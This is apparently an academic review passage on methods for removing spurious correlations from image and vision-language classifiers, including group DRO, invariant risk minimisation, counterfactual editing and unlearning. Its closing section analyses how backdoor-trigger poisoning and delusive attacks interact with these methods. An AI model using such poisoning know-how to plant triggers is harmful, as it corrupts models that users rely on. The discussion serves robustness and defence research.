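Most methods for removing natural bias rely on someone who already knows which cue is spurious, whereas defenders against triggers have to guess. The methods differ mainly in what they need that person to supply, which can be background labels, a division of the data into environments, a record of the confounder, or a way to edit the images.

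### Known groups

If every training picture has a label for its background as well as its class, the simplest remedy is to reweight the pictures. Reweighting divides each picture's weight by the probability of its class label given its background. In the two-region data, 82% of the pictures with grass show cows, so a picture of a cow on grass gets a weight of 1/0.82, or about 1.2, and a picture of another animal on grass gets 1/0.18, or about 5.6. Cows and other animals then have equal total weight both on grass and elsewhere, so grass no longer predicts the label. *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning* treats such reweighting as a form of inverse probability weighting, a standard alternative to backdoor adjustment.

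Some methods don't need background labels. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes Just Train Twice, which trains a simple model first, then trains a second model with extra weight on the examples the first misclassified. This works if those examples are the ones that break the spurious correlation, but some may have been misclassified because they are blurred or mislabelled.

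Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues adapted to large neural networks, replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i))$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. If a group with 99% of the pictures has an average loss of 0.1 and a group with the other 1% has an average loss of 2, the overall average is only 0.119, but group DRO tries to reduce the loss of 2. A low worst-group loss also protects against any change in the groups' proportions, because no mixture of the groups can have a higher average loss than the worst group.

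A large network can undermine this, because it can fit every training picture, including the 56 waterbirds on land. Both objectives are then close to zero and there is nothing left to trade off. Sagawa and colleagues therefore stopped the networks from fitting everything, either with a penalty on large weights 10,000 times the usual one or by ending training early. These are the test results on Waterbirds:

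| Setting | Standard training: average | Standard training: worst group | Group DRO: average | Group DRO: worst group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Strong weight penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |

A network that can't fit all its training images must get some of them wrong. Under standard training, these errors fall mostly on the small groups, which hardly affect the average. Limiting how closely the network fits the data therefore makes standard training much worse on those groups, though it helps group DRO. In the ordinary setting, group DRO still helped on Waterbirds, but on CelebA both methods reached 41.1% accuracy on the worst group. Early stopping raised group DRO's accuracy on that group to 88.3%.

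Models also generalise less well on small groups. With the strong penalty, the gap between training and test accuracy was 15.4 points for the smallest Waterbirds group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues propose adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant chosen by trial. This adds 0.13$C$ for a group of 56 pictures and 0.02$C$ for one of 3,500, so training gives the small group more weight than it would based on training loss alone.

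Training with group labels protects a classifier only against the cues that someone thought to label. *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* found that suppressing one false cue can make a network rely more on another. Retraining only the last layer on data balanced across groups takes less compute than group DRO and gave similar accuracy on Waterbirds, but it depends on the same labels.

### Several environments

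Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues introduced in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), needs no background labels. It needs data from several environments, such as hospitals or regions, in which the false cue is not equally reliable. Let $\Phi$ turn an input into features, let $w$ be a classifier that uses those features, and let $R_e$ be the average loss in environment $e$. The objective is

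$$\min_{\Phi,w}\ \sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{such that } w \text{ minimises } R_e(\,\cdot\circ\Phi)\text{ in every } e$$

In words, find features for which one classifier is the best choice in all environments at once.

Colored MNIST is a test case with two classes, low digits (0 to 4) and high digits (5 to 9). A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a digit's shape predicts its label 75% of the time. Colour agrees with the label in 80% of the images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of the test images. A classifier that uses only colour therefore gets 85% of the training images right on average, but only 10% of the test images.

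The best shape-based classifier is the same in both training environments, because the odds that shape indicates the right label are 3 to 1 in each. The odds for colour are 4 to 1 in one environment and 9 to 1 in the other, so no single colour-based classifier is best in both. IRM requires one classifier to be best in every environment, which rules colour out. The practical version of IRM replaces this constraint with a penalty that applies when scaling the network's scores up or down would lower the loss in any environment. Standard training reached 17.1% accuracy on the test images and IRM reached 66.9%, against a ceiling of 75% for a classifier that uses only shape.

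*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows that IRM's success can depend on the number of training environments. In a linear model with $d$ background features, IRM finds the invariant classifier if there are more than $d$ environments. With $d$ or fewer, some classifier that uses the background also satisfies the constraint and has a lower training loss. Each environment adds roughly one equation that the background weights must satisfy, so with too few equations some combination of background cues looks equally reliable everywhere. Colored MNIST has one false cue and two environments, whereas a collection of photographs may have hundreds of cues and a handful of environments. The paper also shows that, for nonlinear networks, the penalty IRM uses in practice can be almost zero for a classifier that behaves like a standard one when the test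 environment differs enough from the training ones.

### Adjustment inside a network

With a recorded confounder, backdoor adjustment is a weighted average over its values. For photographs, nobody can estimate the probabilities in the formula by counting, because no two pictures are the same. *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning* describes the usual workaround. The network receives the picture $x$ together with a vector $z_j$ that stands for one value of the confounder, and the method averages the outputs over the $m$ values:

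$$\hat P(y\mid do(x))=\sum_{j=1}^{m} f_y(x,z_j)\,P(z_j)$$

To save time, many methods average the vectors first and run the network once, which is only an approximation for a nonlinear network. A bigger weakness is that the vectors are often the average internal representation of all pictures in a class, so the vector for "cow" includes the cow as well as the grass. Some later methods use only the parts of the picture around the object.

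The survey also finds that these methods implicitly redefine "causal feature". In the survey's main graph, the causal feature is a property of the animal that influences both the pixels and the label. The adjustment methods instead treat it as information that the network decodes from the pixels, which reverses the arrow between feature and image.

The formula requires reversing the causal arrow so that it runs from image to feature to label. If the species causes the picture, changing pixels by hand doesn't change the species, so P(cow | *do*(picture)) is the overall share of cows for every picture, and a classifier that followed the formula would ignore its input. Reversing the arrow gives the image an effect to estimate, and this is defensible when the label records an annotator's opinion. But the causal feature is then replaced by whatever the network decodes from the image, which may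 be the grass in the background.

Sui, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Attention for Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Classification*, apply adjustment to networks that classify graphs, in the sense of nodes joined by edges, such as molecules. Their example is a classifier that should recognise molecules that cause mutations. A nitrogen dioxide group is the real sign, but most such molecules in the training data also contain carbon rings. Nobody records which atoms are background, so the method has to estimate that:

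1. A small network gives every atom and bond two scores that add up to 1, one for "causal" and one for "trivial". This splits the molecule into two overlapping parts.
2. Training makes the causal part predict the label and the trivial part predict all classes equally.
3. The method combines the causal part of each molecule with trivial parts of others, inside the network, and trains it to give the same answer every time.

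The third step adjusts for the background by averaging over backgrounds. The second step requires the background part to predict all classes equally, which makes it doubtful which features end up there. If carbon rings predict mutations in the training data, a part that contains the rings can't easily meet this requirement. Training can meet it by moving the rings into the causal part, where the third step no longer varies them. Sui and colleagues report better generalisation on artificial and real data, so this does not always happen, but nothing in the objective prevents it.

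Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Causality and Independence Enhancement for Biased Node Classification*, use a similar split to classify single nodes of a network, and add a penalty that makes the two parts statistically independent. Their justification is hard to follow. They assume that causal and spurious features are independent, and also that the spurious feature is a confounder of the causal feature and the label. With $c$ for the causal feature and $s$ for the spurious one, the ordinary conditional probability is

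$$P(y\mid c)=\sum_s P(y\mid c,s)\,P(s\mid c)$$

If $s$ and $c$ are independent, $P(s\mid c)$ already equals $P(s)$, so the adjustment changes nothing. The method makes more sense if the features are independent in the world but correlated in a biased sample. The penalty then produces much of the effect that the theory attributes to the adjustment.

### Edited examples

Editing training images can supply combinations of object and background that the dataset lacks. A counterfactual example is a training image with its background changed and everything else kept the same. *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning* compares training on such images to a randomised trial, because the editor assigns backgrounds at random. Xiao and colleagues used a simple version of this method when they trained networks on images of objects with random backgrounds.

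Sheth and colleagues describe a system for recognising emotions in images that combines the emotion features of one image with the context features of others inside the network, so it doesn't have to produce a realistic picture. They also describe a method that treats ordinary image alterations as interventions on style. This method depends on the assumption that the alterations leave the content unchanged. Recolouring a digit doesn't change which digit it is, for example, but recolouring a tomato can remove the information needed to tell whether it is ripe.

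Xu, Zeng and Paisley (September 2026), in *Intervention, Not Shared Latents*, tested edited examples where they knew the right answer exactly. In their simulations, a model predicts the sound of an event from a video. Eight kinds of event determine the sound, together with the distance to the source. The appearance of the video, such as its colour, has no effect on the sound but matches the event in the training data. With $x'$ for the video with a new appearance, they compared two ways to use it:

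$$\text{augmentation: } \|f(x)-y\|^2+\|f(x')-y\|^2\qquad \text{consistency: } \|f(x)-y\|^2+\lambda\|f(x)-f(x')\|^2$$

With a perfect correlation in training, the error on videos with independent appearance was 0.183 for standard training, 0.0012 for augmentation and 0.0011 for consistency. The last two are nearly equal, as expected, because two outputs close to the same label must be close to each other. Consistency has an advantage when labels are scarce, because its second term doesn't use them. With labels for 2% of the examples, the errors were 0.0055 for augmentation and 0.0036 for consistency.

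In a variant of Colored MNIST, a model had to produce a tone for each of ten digits, and each digit always appeared in its own colour during training. When the colours changed, the model produced the right tone for 16% of the digits after standard training and 93% after consistency training.

The editor has to know every false cue. Xu and colleagues gave a model three false cues and edited none, one, two or all of them:

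| Each cue predicts the event | None edited | One | Two | All three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always | 0.160 | 0.171 | 0.201 | 0.0001 |
| 80% of the time | 0.0040 | 0.0005 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |

If each of three cues perfectly predicts the label, editing two of them achieves nothing, because the model can still predict the label from the third. When the cues are weaker, each edit helps.

The edit also has to change only the background, and the model has to learn to ignore only that change. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned MMAudio, a program that generates sound for video, to ignore recolouring. Converting a video to greyscale changed the type of sound in 70.8% of cases before fine-tuning and 54.2% afterwards. But the effect of random noise fell by a similar amount, and so did the effect of playing the video backwards, from 58.3% to 43.1%. The program had become less sensitive to changes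 in general, including reversed motion, which should affect the sound.

Xu and colleagues also compared consistency training with IRM and group DRO, which received two environments with different links between colour and event. The error was 0.082 for IRM, 0.077 for group DRO and 0.001 for consistency training. This gap isn't good evidence that IRM and group DRO failed to remove a false cue, because their errors were just as high on data with the training correlations, and so was the error of standard training. Something other than reliance on colour must have kept these models from learning the task.

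### When object and background never separate

Suppose every cow in the training data stands on grass and no other animal does. The rules "cow if it has a cow's shape" and "cow if there is grass" then give the same answer for every training picture. Xu and colleagues prove more generally that under perfect correlation, the false rule has exactly the same training loss as the true one. If the background becomes independent of the class, a rule that uses only the background does no better than guessing.

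When grass perfectly predicts cows in the training data, all the methods that work on existing data fail. Group DRO has no pictures of cows off grass on which to lower the loss. Reweighting would require dividing by a probability of zero. IRM counts grass as an invariant feature if this perfect correlation holds in every environment. Backdoor adjustment requires the probability of a cow given the picture and a background on which no cow appears, which cannot be estimated from the data.

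Edited pictures supply combinations of object and background that are missing from the training data, but the editor decides which part of the picture is background, so the information about which part determines the label comes from the editor. The same procedure could teach a network to rely on grass if someone kept the grass, replaced the cow with a horse and left the label as "cow".

Without such information, the network's inductive biases determine which feature it uses, and they can favour the right one. Xu and colleagues varied how clearly the video showed the event while keeping the correlation perfect. The error on new combinations was 0.263 when the event was faint and 0.0027 when it was very clear. In the clear case, the model had therefore learned to use the event, although nothing in the data required it. Model size made no difference, as models with between 2,700 and 1.1 million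 parameters all relied on appearance when the event was hard to see.

The length of training had opposite effects on either side of perfect correlation. The table gives the error of standard training on new combinations:

| Appearance matches the event by design | 400 steps | 1,500 steps | 6,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% of the time | 0.0099 | 0.0028 | 0.0012 |
| 99% | 0.0519 | 0.0216 | 0.0015 |
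| 100% | 0.1046 | 0.1131 | 0.1320 |

When the background matches the label in fewer than 100% of training examples, the exceptions keep a high loss until the model learns to use the event, so further training removes its reliance on the background. If the match is 100%, there are no exceptions, and further training strengthens that reliance. This agrees with the analysis by Nagarajan and colleagues, in which the relative weight of the background shrinks slowly as long as some examples contradict it.

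The simulation is weak evidence that longer training overcomes a 99% correlation in photographs, because it seems to generate new examples for every step. With 256 examples per step, 6,000 steps at 99% would include about 13,000 different exceptions. Waterbirds has only 56 waterbirds on land, which a network sees repeatedly and can memorise. Longer standard training on Waterbirds raised worst-group accuracy from 6.7% with early stopping to 60.0%, but no further, by which point the network classified every training picture correctly.

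### Standard training as a rival

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had also worked on IRM, tested how much such methods improve on standard training in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2021). They tuned many methods, including standard training, with equal care on seven image collections, each with several domains. Standard training did about as well as the best of the others. Earlier comparisons had apparently used poorly tuned standard training.

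One defense of IRM is that these collections mostly test a kind of shift it wasn't designed for. Sheth and colleagues distinguish diversity shift, where the new data look different, from correlation shift, where the link between a cue and the label changes. A collection that trains on photographs of horses and tests on sketches mainly has diversity shift. IRM was designed for correlation shift, and Colored MNIST has an extreme case of it. This defense is fair, but it also limits the claim for IRM. A correlation rarely goes from 85% to 10% unless someone arranges it, and a user who can't tell in advance which kind of shift to expect has little reason to prefer IRM to well-tuned standard training.

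Nastl and Hardt found that, on tabular data, models using all features beat models restricted to features the researchers had selected as causes of the outcome. They also tried learning methods designed to exploit causal structure, which did no better than standard models given only the causal features. Algorithms that infer causes from the data either failed to run or chose features that performed no better than the researchers' selection.

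One reply is that many non-causal features in those datasets were stable. The methods also differ in what they remove. Nastl and Hardt's causal models discard every effect of the outcome, however reliable. In a photograph of a cow, the animal's shape is an effect of its species, so the same rule would discard almost everything useful. Group DRO and edited examples remove one named cue and keep the rest. The study is therefore strong evidence against choosing features by whether they cause the outcome, but weaker evidence against removing a cue that someone has reason to distrust.

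### Vision-language models and guidance from language

*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (August 2026) uses unlearning to remove false associations. Its method, PURGE, sorts images into a retain set and a forget set. In the most successful version, the retain set shows the object without its usual surroundings, and the forget set shows the surroundings without the object. Training makes the model more likely to report the object in the retain set and less likely to report it in the forget set. The training on the forget set weakens once the model is less confident than it originally was.

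The table shows results on Waterbirds for CLIP, a model that matches images with text:

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP without further training | 90.8% | 44.9% |
| Standard training | 93.5% | 54.4% |
| Group DRO | 83.3% | 73.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the data prepared for PURGE | 81.3% | 77.1% |
| PURGE | 90.9% | 79.6% |

Most of the gain in worst-group accuracy seems to come from the prepared data, since ordinary fine-tuning on it already reached 77.1%. Unlearning added 2.5 points to worst-group accuracy and almost ten to average accuracy. The gain from the data is consistent with the older methods, because objects without their usual surroundings are exceptions to the correlation. If the dataset has no such exceptions, this version of PURGE has nothing to retain. Another version creates them by cutting objects out of their backgrounds,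 which requires an outline of each object.

PURGE made larger models that answer questions about pictures less likely to report objects that weren't there. When a picture showed only an object's typical surroundings, LLaVA-1.6-7B wrongly reported the object in 56% to 65% of cases before PURGE training and 12% to 23% after. The overall benefit is less clear, because the paper gives two different accuracies for the same PURGE-trained model on one benchmark, 71.9% and 78.3%. According to the paper, the method also depends on the program that finds the background cues, and may work less well when object and background are closely entangled.

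*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (Gowda, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses language to give an ordinary image classifier information that its training labels lack. A label such as "3" doesn't indicate what a waterbird is or which classes resemble each other. The paper supplies this information in two ways. Explicit guidance adds a penalty that makes similarities between the network's image features match similarities between written class descriptions. Implicit guidance passes the image features through a fixed block taken from a language model before classification.

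On Waterbirds, accuracy for waterbirds on land rose from 12.5% to 18.2% with explicit guidance and 20.2% with implicit guidance. The relative gain is large, but the classifier still misclassifies about four out of five of these birds. A network can learn from a description that waterbirds have webbed feet, but if the description also mentions lakes, the network learns the correlation between waterbirds and water backgrounds that the training was supposed to break.

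### Whether these methods stop attackers

Liu, Tang and colleagues argue that methods for distribution shift can often be used for AI safety, and vice versa, when the definitions in the two areas match. The definitions match only partly for attacks on classifiers.

Changed backgrounds are the closest case. Group DRO lowers the average loss within each group, so 86% accuracy on the worst group describes a typical picture in that group. An attacker looks for the worst one. For this, *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning* gives a version of training on edited pictures that takes the maximum over backgrounds instead of the average:

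$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{b}\ \ell\big(\theta;(x_i^{(b)},y_i)\big)$$

Here $x_i^{(b)}$ is picture $i$ with background $b$. The formula is that of adversarial training, with background changes in place of small perturbations. Training this way protects the classifier against the backgrounds that the search covers, provided the edits are realistic and the search finds the harmful backgrounds.

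There is no reason to expect training with group labels for water and land backgrounds to make a classifier resistant to imperceptible perturbations, which leave both the bird and the background in place. Gowda and colleagues are unusual in testing one method against both background reliance and such perturbations. On CIFAR-10, explicit guidance made networks somewhat more robust at every attack strength. Implicit guidance, which worked better on Waterbirds, made them less robust to weak attacks and more robust to strong ones. However, they used only a ten-step attack. A fixed block in the middle of the network may simply make it harder for such an attack to find the right direction, without making the network more robust, so the result should be tested with stronger and adaptive attacks.

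Methods that rely on existing data fail against delusive attacks, because these attacks leave no training examples that contradict the spurious correlation. Adversarial training still helps because it edits the inputs, much as training on counterfactual examples does.

Methods that find exceptions automatically can help an attacker who has planted a backdoor trigger. In the red-square attack, a horse labeled "dog" looks like a neglected exception until the network has learned the trigger. If the first model in Just Train Twice stops training before that point, it predicts the poisoned labels incorrectly, and the second model gives those pictures extra weight. If it stops later, it fits the poisoned labels well, and the pictures get no extra weight. The user can't tell which has happened, because accuracy on clean pictures may look normal in both cases.
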